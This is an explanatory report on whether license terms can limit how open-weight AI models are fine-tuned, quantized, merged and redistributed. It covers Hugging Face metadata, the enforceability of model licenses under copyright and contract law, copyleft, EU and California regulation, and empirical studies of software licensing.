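# Can license terms slow the spread and modification of open-weight AI models?

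## Open weights, derivatives and model licenses

An AI model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns a prompt into text or an image. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as files. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it without asking the developer each time. Developers who publish weights often attach a license that sets out what recipients may do with them. Some licenses allow nearly anything. Others bar commercial use, forbid specific uses such as surveillance, or require anyone who publishes an altered version to pass on the same terms. Most of the evidence on whether such terms change what people do with the models comes from one website, the Hugging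 Face Hub. The company Hugging Face says the Hub holds over 2 million models. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan by the software analyst firm RedMonk, covered about 2.9 million in May 2026.

### Four ways to make a derivative

A derivative, or child, is a model made from another model, its parent or base model. There are four common ways to make one.

Fine-tuning continues the parent model's training on new data, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety protections, as Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*.

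An adapter is a small set of weights added to a base model, whose own weights stay unchanged. Its maker trains the additional weights, often by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and publishes them without the base model's weights. The release usually consists of the adapter weights and a configuration file, according to *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page for beginners. It also has to name the exact version of the base model, because the adapter is useless without it.

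A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and therefore has several parents. (The course page uses "merged model" differently, for a base model with one adapter folded into its weights.)

Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision, with the aim of shrinking the file without making a different model. At 16 bits each, 30 billion parameters fill about 60 gigabytes; at 4 bits they fill about 15, which a good personal computer can hold. Developers sometimes quantize their own models. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), for example, offers two quantized builds of the company's 30-billion-parameter model.

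*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the Hub, traces one small family, the 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Eighteen of them, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, come directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tunes, in a tree that spans five generations.

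The effect of license terms depends on where the developers they deter are in the family tree. Terms that deterred all thirteen quantizers would have left the Granite family with thirteen fewer members, while deterring just the two fine-tuners would have left it with 130 fewer, unless the later developers had found another starting point.

### How the Hub records parents and licenses

The Hugging Face Hub relies on uploaders to report a model's ancestry. A repository can include a text file, called the model card, with a block of metadata at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders enter a license identifier, such as `apache-2.0`, in the `license` field and the name of the parent model, or of several parents for a merge, in the `base_model` field. The Hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantization, though the uploader can also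 specify this. These entries become tags on the model's page, which researchers collect in bulk.

Model cards are optional, according to Hugging Face's course chapter *Building a model card*, and Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models had none. Of the 760,460 models that Stalnaker and colleagues collected in July 2024, 15.4% declared a base model and 37.8% declared a license. In RedMonk's scan almost two years later, nearly 70% of models still had no license label. When Stalnaker and colleagues read the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models without a license tag, they found license information for only 16, and for nine of those they had to follow a link to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

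The entries that do exist contain errors. Stalnaker and colleagues counted 675 models listed as their own parent, and 2,501 declarations of a base model that they could not match to anything on the Hub. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave a parent's name without its owner, which is ambiguous when, for example, 40 models share the name "roberta-base". The Hub also checks license labels against a fixed list, and one uploader reported in the forum thread *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?* that it had rejected the correct label for a model under Meta's Llama 3.1 license. That label has since come into wide use. Licenses that are not on the list go under "other", with a name and a link if the uploader supplies them.

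A missing parent tag removes a model from its parent's count, and can also remove the models derived from it. One of the ten most-used base models in Stalnaker and colleagues' data was `unsloth/llama-3-8b-bnb-4bit`, whose name marks it as a 4-bit quantized copy of Meta's Llama 3. It declared no parent, so the 2,363 models that named it as their base were not linked to Meta's model. It was also tagged with the Llama 2 license.

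License tags can also be wrong. RedMonk notes that some models built with Llama carry an Apache label that their uploaders had no right to apply, and that its own scan has to count them as Apache-licensed anyway. The Hub records only the label, not the terms that legally apply.

These errors may be more common under some licenses than others. Someone who ignored the parent model's license terms has a reason not to name the parent, unlike someone who started from an Apache-licensed model. If such omissions are common, restrictively licensed models will appear to have fewer derivatives than they do.

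### Kinds of license

A permissive license allows nearly any use if recipients keep the required notices. Apache 2.0 and MIT, both originally software licenses, are the usual choices. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0.

Copyleft, or share-alike, licenses also let people use a model for any purpose, but whoever distributes a modified version must put it under the same license or a compatible one. Examples include CC-BY-SA-4.0, a Creative Commons license, and the GPL, a software license that some uploaders apply to models.

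Non-commercial licenses forbid use for profit. The model card for Cohere's *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*, a 111-billion-parameter language model, lists the Creative Commons license CC-BY-NC and also requires users to follow the company's acceptable use policy.

RAIL, short for Responsible AI License, is a family of licenses with use restrictions, which are clauses that forbid specific uses. The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group that promotes these licenses, reserves the name OpenRAIL for those that otherwise permit free reuse, including commercial reuse. The first OpenRAIL license for a model came with BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research workshop, and an adapted version covers the image generator Stable Diffusion. OpenRAIL licenses require derivatives to keep the use restrictions. For example, a company that fine-tunes an OpenRAIL model into a chatbot may sell it under its own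 commercial license, but that license must repeat the original's use restrictions. The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft, although the resemblance is only partial because the rest of the license may change. The group also says that OpenRAIL licenses are not open source, because the standard definition of open source rules out limits on the field of use.

Some companies write their own licenses. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allows commercial use, but a firm whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license. Anyone who distributes a derivative must supply a copy of the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". All licensees must follow an acceptable use policy.

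Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, require distributors to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreements. The terms also define "model derivatives" more broadly than the Hub does. A model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative under the terms, even though it contains none of Gemma's weights and fits none of the Hub's four categories.

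Both companies have since used permissive terms, Meta for Muse Glimmer and Google for Gemma 4 in April 2026. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google told developers they could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google evidently thinks its older terms burdened some people, but the announcement is not evidence of how many people those terms stopped.

Non-commercial, RAIL and company licenses are all restrictive, in the sense that they limit who may use a model or what they may use it for. Researchers label licenses less consistently. Stalnaker and colleagues use "restrictive" to mean copyleft, while Laufer and colleagues call the non-commercial CC-BY-NC a copyleft license, although it does not require derivatives to carry the same license.

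### What a license might change

The number of derivatives is the simplest thing to measure, but a quantized copy counts the same as a heavily retrained model, and the total depends a good deal on a few prolific uploaders. In July 2024 one account, mradermacher, had 4,610 models on the Hub and another, TheBloke, had 3,863. Both are best known for quantized copies of other people's work. If a license deterred two or three such uploaders, the drop in the count would overstate the loss to users.

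Derivatives also differ from their parents, to varying degrees, in their tasks, languages, quality of documentation and licenses. A license could change which kinds of derivatives people make without changing the total number. For instance, non-commercial terms might deter companies but not hobbyists.

The most important outcome for AI safety is whether safety restrictions survive in the derivatives. These restrictions can be either written prohibitions or refusal behavior. The older Gemma terms, for example, prohibit sexually explicit uses such as sexual chatbots. Refusal behavior comes from safety training, in which developers adjust the weights of many models so that they decline harmful requests.

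A derivative model can lose its license's use restrictions but keep its trained refusals, or the reverse. If an uploader quantizes a Gemma model and leaves the license field blank, the listing no longer shows Google's restrictions, but the model's refusals remain largely intact. A fine-tuner can deliberately remove a model's safety training and still copy Google's terms word for word into the repository. A developer can also train a model to refuse and then release it under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions to pass on. The Hugging Face Hub has a standard field for the license but none for refusals, so a researcher who wants to know whether a derivative still refuses must run it or trust its name and model card.

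### The causal question

Measuring a license's effect on the number of derivatives requires knowing how many the same model would have had under other terms. Suppose a model under restrictive terms has 200 derivatives and would otherwise have had 300. The license then reduced the number by 100. But the developer released the model only once, so nobody can observe the 300.

No one can observe how many derivatives a restricted model would have had under a permissive license, so it has to be compared with a different model that was released under one. If the restricted model has 200 derivatives but would have had 300 under a permissive license, and the other model has 100, restriction appears to double the number of derivatives when it actually cut the number by a third. In general, the gap between the two groups is the license's effect plus the gap that would have existed if every developer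 had chosen the same license. That second gap can be much larger than the license's effect, and it can favor either group.

Model quality is one source of bias when comparing how many derivatives models have under different licenses. Meta and Google had the money to build strong models and the lawyers to write their own terms, and people fine-tune strong models whatever the license. Size biases the comparison in the other direction for some models, since a student can fine-tune a small model on a single graphics card, while few people can afford to retrain one with 111 billion parameters like Cohere's. Cohere's model also has a non-commercial license, so researchers could not tell from a low count whether the size or the license had put people off. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a "model", because developers often release several sizes at once, and Laufer and colleagues treat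 each size as a separate base with its own family.

Release date matters because derivatives accumulate. The largest families on the Hub grew slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, so two models of different ages may be at different stages of growth. When Google released Gemma 4, it counted over 100,000 variants of its Gemma models. All of them came from models under the older terms, so comparing that count with Gemma 4's at release would not show that the older terms worked better. Correcting for age is harder for early models because the Hub began logging creation dates only in March 2022 and gave everything older the same date.

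Models with restrictive terms are often also gated, so users must log in, accept conditions or wait for approval before they can download them. Stalnaker and colleagues encountered such gates on more than 7,000 models, particularly those from Google and Meta and models built on them. A lower count for gated models could therefore be due entirely to the gate rather than the license.

Popularity is the hardest of these factors to account for. People tend to build on popular models, and the most-used bases in the 2024 data included both DistilBERT, a small language model under Apache 2.0 with 5,240 declared children, and Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator under an OpenRAIL license with 4,776. But a license may itself reduce downloads, for instance when a company's lawyers rule a model out, and each new derivative brings its parent more attention. Comparing only models with similar download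 figures can therefore remove part of the license's effect, while ignoring downloads may lead researchers to attribute the effect of a model's appeal to its license.

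## What restrictive and copyleft terms require, and whom they can bind

A license can change what people build only through the obligations it imposes and the consequences they expect for ignoring them. If a hobbyist fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model and wants to upload the result to the Hub, her obligations depend heavily on which model she started from.

### What four licenses require of a fine-tuner

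If she started from one of the older Gemma models, she has to give every recipient a copy of Google's terms, mark the files she changed, and include a notice file with a sentence Google supplies. She can add her own terms if they don't conflict with Google's. Under the pass-on clause, she also has to repeat Google's use restrictions in her own license and tell recipients about them.

If a developer who has fine-tuned Gemma breaches any term, Google may terminate the agreement, and she must then delete her fine-tune and every copy of Gemma she controls. This is a serious threat to a company with a product built on Gemma, but it doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do so once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

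OpenRAIL-M, the version of OpenRAIL for models, has a pass-on clause too. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), which covers a code-writing model from the BigCode research collaboration, the restrictions in the new license need only be similar to the original ones. Anyone who shares a modified version must also supply a model card at least as good as the original card.

Apart from Meta's acceptable use policy, Llama's license mostly requires fine-tuners to give credit by following its labeling and naming rules. The licenses for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models also barred licensees from using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, quote this clause as a reason other developers can't reuse Meta's license for their own models. A developer who generated training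 examples with Llama 2 and fine-tuned a rival model on them would have breached the license, even though the rival model contained none of Meta's weights.

The strictest of the four covers FLUX.1 [dev], an image generator. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* lets the hobbyist publish a fine-tune only for non-commercial purposes, and every restriction on the original also applies to her version, including bans on military use, surveillance and biometric processing. She has to supply the license, display the company's copyright notice and state that she modified the model. Any breach ends her rights automatically, and the company can also end them at any time by giving notice.

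Another FLUX clause forbids people to circumvent usage restrictions or enable functions disabled in the model. A fine-tune that restored content the developer had deliberately trained out would arguably breach it, so this clause comes closer to protecting safety training than a list of forbidden uses does. The license is less clear about whether an artist may sell FLUX images. One clause allows commercial use of outputs, but the definition of a non-commercial purpose excludes payment arising from the model "or its output".

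The licenses also differ in who has a legal relationship with whom. Under the FLUX license, everyone who downloads the hobbyist's fine-tune gets their rights directly from Black Forest Labs. Under OpenRAIL-M, the original developer binds the hobbyist, and she is supposed to bind the people who download from her. Google requires Gemma's distributors to pass on its restrictions, but its terms also purport to bind anyone who uses the model, wherever they got it.

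### Copyright and contract

A developer who wants to hold the hobbyist to these terms can try copyright law or contract law.

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. A license gives others permission to do so, and anyone who breaks one of its conditions loses that permission and becomes an infringer. Copyright appeals to licensors mainly because it binds everyone, including people who never saw the license. Open-source software licenses get much of their force this way. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of one such license were enforceable copyright conditions.

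But some license terms are covenants rather than conditions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that under US case law, conditions limit the permission itself, while covenants are promises that a licensor can enforce only through contract law. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court required a connection between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A duty to attach a notice when distributing a model has that connection, but a ban on using the model for medical advice has a much weaker one, since giving medical advice isn't copying. So the use restrictions, which matter most for safety, might fall outside copyright law even if copyright fully protected the weights.

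A contract doesn't require the developer to own anything, but it binds only people who agreed to it. Clicking "I accept" on a gated page is good evidence of agreement, while a link to the terms at the bottom of a page is poor evidence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that users had no real notice of.

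Even a clearly accepted contract can be unenforceable. Some US courts hold that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. In those courts, a developer without a copyright in its weights may lose its contract claim as well as its copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be even harder to enforce than use restrictions, because antitrust law and related doctrines also count against them.

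Use policies outside the license are the weakest of all. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hub in January 2026 had an acceptable use policy. That count excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it. Most of the models carry Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use and redistribute them and leaves little room for a separate document to restrict those rights.

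### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because copyright requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. The US Copyright Office has applied this requirement to AI-generated material, as did a federal court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023). Copyright also excludes purely functional things such as procedures, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn inputs into outputs.

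People shape a model's weights by choosing the data, picking the algorithm and adjusting the settings, which could make them the weights' authors. A photographer gets a copyright for roughly similar choices, although the camera records the image. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether the choices made in training are enough for authorship.

Under another theory in the same paper, training compresses the data, so the weights are a compressed copy of the training set or a work derived from it. Copyright would then cover the weights, but this would not help most licensors, because the rights would belong largely to the people who wrote the books and took the photographs in the training set. A developer could try to claim the training set as its own compilation, but Henderson and Lemley think that argument is tenuous. It would also be awkward to make in public,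 because developers facing lawsuits from authors have been telling courts that their models rarely or never store copies of the training material.

More recent work has not resolved the question. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent, although they too think protection is unlikely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the US Copyright Act does not settle whether weights are a copy of the works a model learned from. Under its interpretation, a work could count as fixed in the weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them. This concerns what developers owe authors, and only indirectly what fine-tuners owe developers.

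Most of this analysis concerns US law, and a developer might have a stronger case elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley think it is mostly good if these terms are unenforceable, since the terms can discourage research and restrict competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Their legal analysis doesn't depend on these preferences, and Chae and colleagues, who want stronger use policies, reach much the same conclusion about weights.

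### A copy obtained without accepting any terms

Suppose the hobbyist clicks to accept Google's terms, downloads a Gemma model and publishes her fine-tune without a license. A stranger then downloads it from her page. The hobbyist has broken her agreement, and Google could in principle sue her. Google's case against the stranger depends on whether copyright protects the weights and whether the stranger ever agreed to any terms.

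| | Copyright protects the weights | Copyright does not protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepted the terms | Contract claim, plus an infringement claim if the broken term is a condition | Contract claim only, which some US courts may reject |
| The user never accepted the terms | Infringement claim for copying without permission | Probably no claim |

The stranger never accepted the terms, so if Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, he is probably free to do as he likes. Google's terms state that using Gemma amounts to accepting them, and Google would have a better case if it could prove that he had read them and knew he was using Gemma. But the hobbyist left out the notice that would have told him. The pass-on clause is supposed to prevent this, and it works only if the people it binds comply.

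The same gap exists for outputs. Henderson and Lemley point out that a user can post a model's outputs online, where a competitor who has not agreed to the terms can collect and train on them.

Long chains of derived models make this problem worse. IBM's Granite 3.1 family has five generations. If a family that deep had restrictive terms, uploaders would have to pass them on at every step. One who carelessly left them out early in the chain could free everyone downstream from any contract, though not from copyright if it turns out to apply.

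### Who could enforce OpenRAIL-M

Another problem with OpenRAIL-M is the wording of the clause that requires distributors to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreements. As the lawyer Kyle Mitchell reads it in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, distributors must make the restrictions enforceable, but nothing clearly obliges them to enforce anything, and the clause doesn't specify who may enforce them.

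In his example, BigScience, the group behind BLOOM, releases a new model. A company improves it, and somebody uses the company's version to harass a person online. The company could presumably sue the harasser, because the two have an agreement. It is unclear whether BigScience or the victim could sue the harasser, whether the company has to act at all, and whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

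A later sentence of the license obliges distributors to "require" their users to comply with the restrictions. Mitchell thinks "agree to comply" would have been much safer, because lawyers reliably read "agree" as the sign of a contract. "Require" might mean warning violators, threatening them or taking them to court, and he says he could argue it either way.

Software law offers a possible model for letting outsiders enforce a license. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio over source code it said the company owed under the GPL. It sued as a buyer of televisions, though it hadn't written the code. The legal question was whether the GPL was meant to benefit such buyers, which would let them enforce it. A harassment victim who wanted to enforce OpenRAIL-M would have to argue that the license was meant to benefit them, an argument the FLUX license expressly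 rules out.

Mitchell describes a stronger license that he could have written. It would clearly require distributors to bind their users to the terms, enforce those terms, and report suspected violations to the original developer. It would also let victims sue. Such a license would probably deter more abuse, but it would make ordinary companies more nervous about building on the model because they would have to police their customers.

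He suspects that the drafters of OpenRAIL-M cared at least partly about expressing ethical concern. The license could still be useful. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) suggests treating RAIL terms as tools for establishing norms rather than as binding contracts, but acknowledges that they may lead some commercial users to comply with the terms.

### Copyleft for weights

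Copyleft addresses a different worry, that a company will take freely shared code, improve it and sell the result without sharing the improvements. Programmers who release code under the GPL generally want people to copy and change it, so the GPL allows both but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the source code and the license. Someone who modifies a program for private use doesn't have to share the changes.

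If copyleft works as intended, derivatives will keep the license, but there won't necessarily be fewer of them. Companies that want to keep their changes secret may avoid a copyleft model, while other developers may prefer one whose derivatives must stay open. If the license did reduce the number of derivatives, that would be a side effect, and possibly one that the person who chose it didn't want.

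Applying copyleft to models is hard because it is unclear what counts as a model's source code. Programmers write source code and compile it into machine code that is difficult to edit, so the GPL requires distributors to provide the version people prefer to work on. LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body, points out that weights are data, and developers can fine-tune them directly. On that view, the weights are their own source, and publishing them satisfies the license. But someone who wants to understand or rebuild the model also needs the training code and data, and the developer often has no right to publish the data.

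A model's owner can also profit from it without distributing it. The GPL's duties apply to distribution, which doesn't include letting customers use a model through a website. A variant called the AGPL was written to close this gap for software, but it requires only people who modify the program to disclose source to online users.

Duan and colleagues tested how license terms apply in practice with MG Analyzer, a program that encodes license clauses as logical rules and applies them to a described project. One test combined a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL with a Chinese one under the GPL. Selling access to the combined model triggered warnings about disclosing source. Selling the text it generated triggered no such warnings, and neither did offering the unmodified AGPL model on its own as a paid service.

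Non-commercial Creative Commons licenses had a similar gap. The program flagged selling access to a model built from two models under these licenses, but not selling the text it generated. Duan and colleagues had set the program to read the licenses broadly, treating weights as source code, so a literal reading would flag even less. These results are logical deductions from the license texts, and a court might read them differently.

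The GPL also conflicts directly with use restrictions. It lets recipients use the work for any purpose and forbids distributors from imposing further restrictions, while OpenRAIL-M requires distributors to impose use restrictions. A developer who merges a GPL model with an OpenRAIL-M model can therefore keep the merged model private but can't publish it without breaching one of the two licenses.

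Copyleft is a poor way to preserve safety training. A developer could fine-tune a GPL-licensed model to remove its refusals and publish the result while complying with the license. The GPL would then guarantee everyone else's right to copy and improve the uncensored version.

### Mismatched licenses and the ModelGo alternative

In practice, uploaders mix these licenses freely. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal problems that result. One is mismatch, where a developer puts a software or content license on a model. Another, which the paper calls proliferation, covers copyleft violations and inconsistent copyleft terms. The paper also reports conflicts between the licenses of a project's components.

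The earlier Duan paper gives the example of a model called MixLoRA. Its developers released it under Apache 2.0, but they had fine-tuned it from Llama 2, which has Meta's own license, on a dataset under a non-commercial Creative Commons license. A company that looked only at the Apache label would conclude that it could sell the model. Even without such conflicts, models very often carry licenses written for works such as text and images. In May 2025 the Hub had 9,730 models under one of these licenses, CC-BY-NC-4.0, and 770 of them had been downloaded at least a thousand times.

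Researchers tend to call such cases violations, which goes further than current law does. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) classes a permissively licensed child of a strongly copyleft parent as a breach of the parent's license. It treats some other combinations, such as a copyleft child of a permissively licensed parent, only as risk indicators, because how software licensing rules apply to models is still unsettled. The same doubt applies to the first group, since relabeling the child may breach no enforceable obligation if nobody holds a copyright in the parent's weights. Duan, Du and colleagues acknowledge this objection, along with the argument that people needn't comply with a license they never signed. They still think developers should worry, because a problem in one model spreads to its descendants and is hard to repair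 when nobody knows all the dependencies.

ModelGo is a family of licenses written for AI models with the help of a Singapore law firm. Developers choose from options much like those of Creative Commons: attribution, non-commercial use, no derivatives, responsible use and share-alike. The licenses define terms such as "derivative" for machine learning and cover models that companies offer as online services. ModelGo gets full marks for clarity in a comparison of about 50 licenses, but its creators did the scoring, and OpenRAIL-M also gets full marks.

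Adoption has been slow. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, received the first ModelGo submission in February 2025. In July 2026 Moming Duan, the first author of both papers, was still asking on the Initiative's license-review mailing list for a decision on the two most permissive versions. According to the December 2025 submission form, no project used either version.

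The copyleft version made less progress. Duan tried to settle the source question by replacing the phrase "Source Code Form" with "Preferred Adaptable Form", but conceded in *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0* that someone might call access through an API adaptable, since users can adapt the outputs with prompts. In December 2025 Duan withdrew the license from review, citing the trouble over the preferred form and the lack of a clear gap for the license to fill. The discussion continued in *Output derivatives clause*, where Berkus (2026) wanted a definitive answer on whether a license can cover derivatives made from a model's outputs, even if the answer is that weak copyright in outputs makes this impossible.

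The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) presents a license that, like ModelGo, fits the components of a model better than software licenses do. But OpenMDW is permissive, so it doesn't require derivatives to stay open.

### When terms deter

Legal uncertainty weakens a license without making it worthless, because people also respond to the chance that a claim might succeed. Consider someone who cares only about money. License terms deter this person when

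probability of enforcement × loss if enforced > gain from breach.

To use invented figures, a hobbyist might face a 0.1% chance of enforcement and a $1,000 loss if it happens, for an expected loss of $1. Ten minutes spent preparing notice files is worth more than that. A company might face a 5% chance of enforcement and a $2 million loss, for an expected loss of $100,000. It would comply unless it stood to gain more than that from the breach.

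The company's 0.05 probability could combine a 50% chance that the developer notices the breach, a 20% chance that it then sues and a 50% chance that it wins. If a court in another case ruled that copyright doesn't protect weights, and the chance of winning dropped to 10%, the company's expected loss would fall to $20,000. A single ruling could therefore weaken every license on the Hub, though mostly for companies, because the hobbyist's expected loss of $1 was already too small to be a deterrent.

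How much a company gains by breaching a license depends on the alternatives. If an equally good model is available under Apache 2.0, the company gains almost nothing by ignoring a non-commercial license, and even a small legal risk will lead it to choose the Apache model. The restricted model then has one fewer derivative, but the total number of derivatives stays the same. If the restricted model is far better than anything else, the company gains a lot from breach, so license terms have the least influence on the models that people most want to use.

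Lawyers who discussed the ModelGo drafts took a similar view. One analysis in the mailing-list thread *Please review revised ModelGo licenses* argued that only a small number of commercial users would be worth suing over copyleft, and that the obligation would make the license risky for them and probably make no difference to anyone else. A reviewer in that thread objected that licenses should contain terms people can understand and will try to follow, not terms most of them will ignore.

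As that objection suggests, the formula leaves out the many people who follow rules without calculating. It also leaves out large companies whose lawyers reject a license they find unclear, whatever the odds of a lawsuit. Mitchell adds that a credible threat works on people who read the terms and know they can be found and held to account. That group includes established firms but not anonymous uploaders who want to remove a model's refusals, so license terms probably have their strongest effect on the people least likely to cause the harms the terms forbid.

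### How regulation affects the choice of license

Regulation affects developers' incentives when they choose a license. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, requires developers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. Chae and colleagues explain that Article 53(2) generally exempts models released under a "free and open-source license". The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

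A developer who uses a restrictive license can therefore lose the exemption. The FLUX license, which bars all commercial use, is hard to describe as free and open-source. The use restrictions in Gemma's terms, OpenRAIL-M and the Llama license conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition. European regulators don't have to adopt that definition, and they could reasonably be more lenient toward narrow safety restrictions than toward commercial ones.

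For models below the threshold, the exemption encourages developers to choose permissive licenses over ones with use restrictions meant to promote safety. The effect is probably modest, because a company that wants businesses to build on its model has good reason to document it anyway, and developers of the largest models must provide the documentation whichever license they choose. A separate standard for digital public goods, which are open technologies meant to serve public purposes, also discourages use restrictions. It excludes RAIL licenses because the Open Source Initiative has not approved them, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026).

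California, by contrast, requires some license restrictions. Its AI Transparency Act makes certain AI providers build hidden marks into generated content so that people can trace it. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep this feature, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed it. Apache 2.0 contains no such requirement and its copyright grant is irrevocable, so a provider covered by the Act could hardly comply by releasing a model under Apache 2.0 alone.

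## What license studies of software and research materials found

Researchers have measured some effects of license terms on software and biological research materials, which were licensed long before anyone published model weights. The software studies cover millions of projects, but they mostly compare projects whose owners chose their own licenses, so other differences between the projects may explain the results. Studies of engineered mice and human gene data are much smaller but come closer to isolating the effect of the terms.

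### License changes in software projects

Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, searched 131,171,379 public software projects for license files and found that 83% had never had one. Copyright law reserves all rights by default, so nobody may legally reuse code from these projects without permission. The search missed licenses written inside source files, so the true share of unlicensed projects is somewhat lower. Earlier studies found far smaller shares, mainly because they looked at better-kept projects. Among GitHub projects with more than 1,000 stars, for example, only 10.5% had no license.

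Only about 8% of projects that had ever used a copyleft license later dropped or replaced it, compared with roughly a quarter for weak copyleft licenses, which let people combine the code with proprietary software. These figures cover license changes by project owners, not what happens to the license when someone else builds on the code.

Jahanshahi and colleagues estimated how a license affects a project by studying about 23,600 projects that had switched between a permissive and a restrictive license. For each project, they subtracted activity in the year after it adopted its first license from activity in the year after it adopted its latest one. They used a regression to compare projects that had become permissive with those that had become restrictive, adjusting for programming language, age and several other factors.

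The projects that became permissive did slightly better at attracting downstream projects (those that build on them). The researchers report an odds ratio of about 1.10, which they read as 10% higher odds of an increase. That reading is doubtful because an odds ratio normally describes a yes-or-no outcome, while the outcome here is a difference between two counts. The 1.10 comes from exponentiating a regression coefficient of about 0.095, which amounts to a tenth of one downstream project if the regression used raw counts, or a difference of roughly 10% if it used logarithms.

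For the projects' own growth, the results for C and C++ were the opposite of those for Python. The table gives the reported ratios for switching to a permissive license rather than a restrictive one, so a ratio above 1 favors the permissive switch.

| Change in | C/C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.95 | no significant difference reported |
| Commits (saved changes) | 0.77 | no significant difference reported |
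| Files | 0.89 | 2.02 |
| Months with activity | 0.89 | 1.05 |

Jahanshahi and colleagues suggest that each programming language has its own licensing culture, with C programmers more attached to copyleft. They report only an overall figure for downstream use, without breaking it down by language.

Together, all the predictors in the regression account for only 2% to 9% of the variation in what happened to these projects, depending on the outcome. On one standard measure, the direction of the license change accounts for about 0.2% of the joint variation in outcomes, compared with 11% for the time since a project's last commit. A weak predictor can still have a real effect, and a sample of 23,600 projects is large enough to detect even a small one. But nobody could use these results to forecast how a new license would affect a particular project.

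A bigger problem is that the regression compares projects that turned permissive with projects that turned restrictive, but compares neither with projects that kept their license. Suppose the two groups' average changes in downstream projects differ by ten. The permissive group could have gained five while the restrictive group lost five, or gained ten while the restrictive group stayed the same, or lost five while the restrictive group lost fifteen. In the last case, either kind of license change would be followed by a loss, and an owner who wanted more users might do best to keep the existing license. Telling these cases apart requires a group of similar projects that kept their license over the same period, which the study lacks. Such a group would also show how much projects slow down with age. The median project in the sample made six fewer commits in the later year than in the earlier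 one, and the license change alone probably doesn't explain that decline.

Deliberate license changes are harder to interpret than accidental ones, although Jahanshahi and colleagues argue that being deliberate makes them good natural experiments. An owner may, for example, switch to a permissive license because a large company has asked to use the code, and the company's use would then appear in the data as a benefit of the switch.

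The study's category of restrictive licenses also leaves out the kinds that matter for AI models. It consists of copyleft licenses, weak copyleft licenses and a few others, including CC-BY, which requires little more than credit. It includes no non-commercial licenses and none that forbid particular uses, so the 1.10 figure doesn't measure the effect of terms like those on Gemma or FLUX.

### Copied code

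*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026), a companion study by the same three researchers, looked at copying, which resembles making model derivatives more closely than ordinary software dependence does. A programmer who copies a file has a separate version to change at will, whereas a program that depends on a library normally fetches it from its publisher.

The researchers sampled 572,173 projects of varied size, age and activity and found that 78% had at least one file that someone had copied. When they considered the license alone, projects under permissive and copyleft licenses both had above-average odds of being copied from. But after they adjusted for size, activity, popularity and language, permissive licenses were associated with more copying in Python, C/C++ and JavaScript, with no significant difference in other languages. Copyleft licenses were generally associated with less copying,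 except in JavaScript, where they were associated with more.

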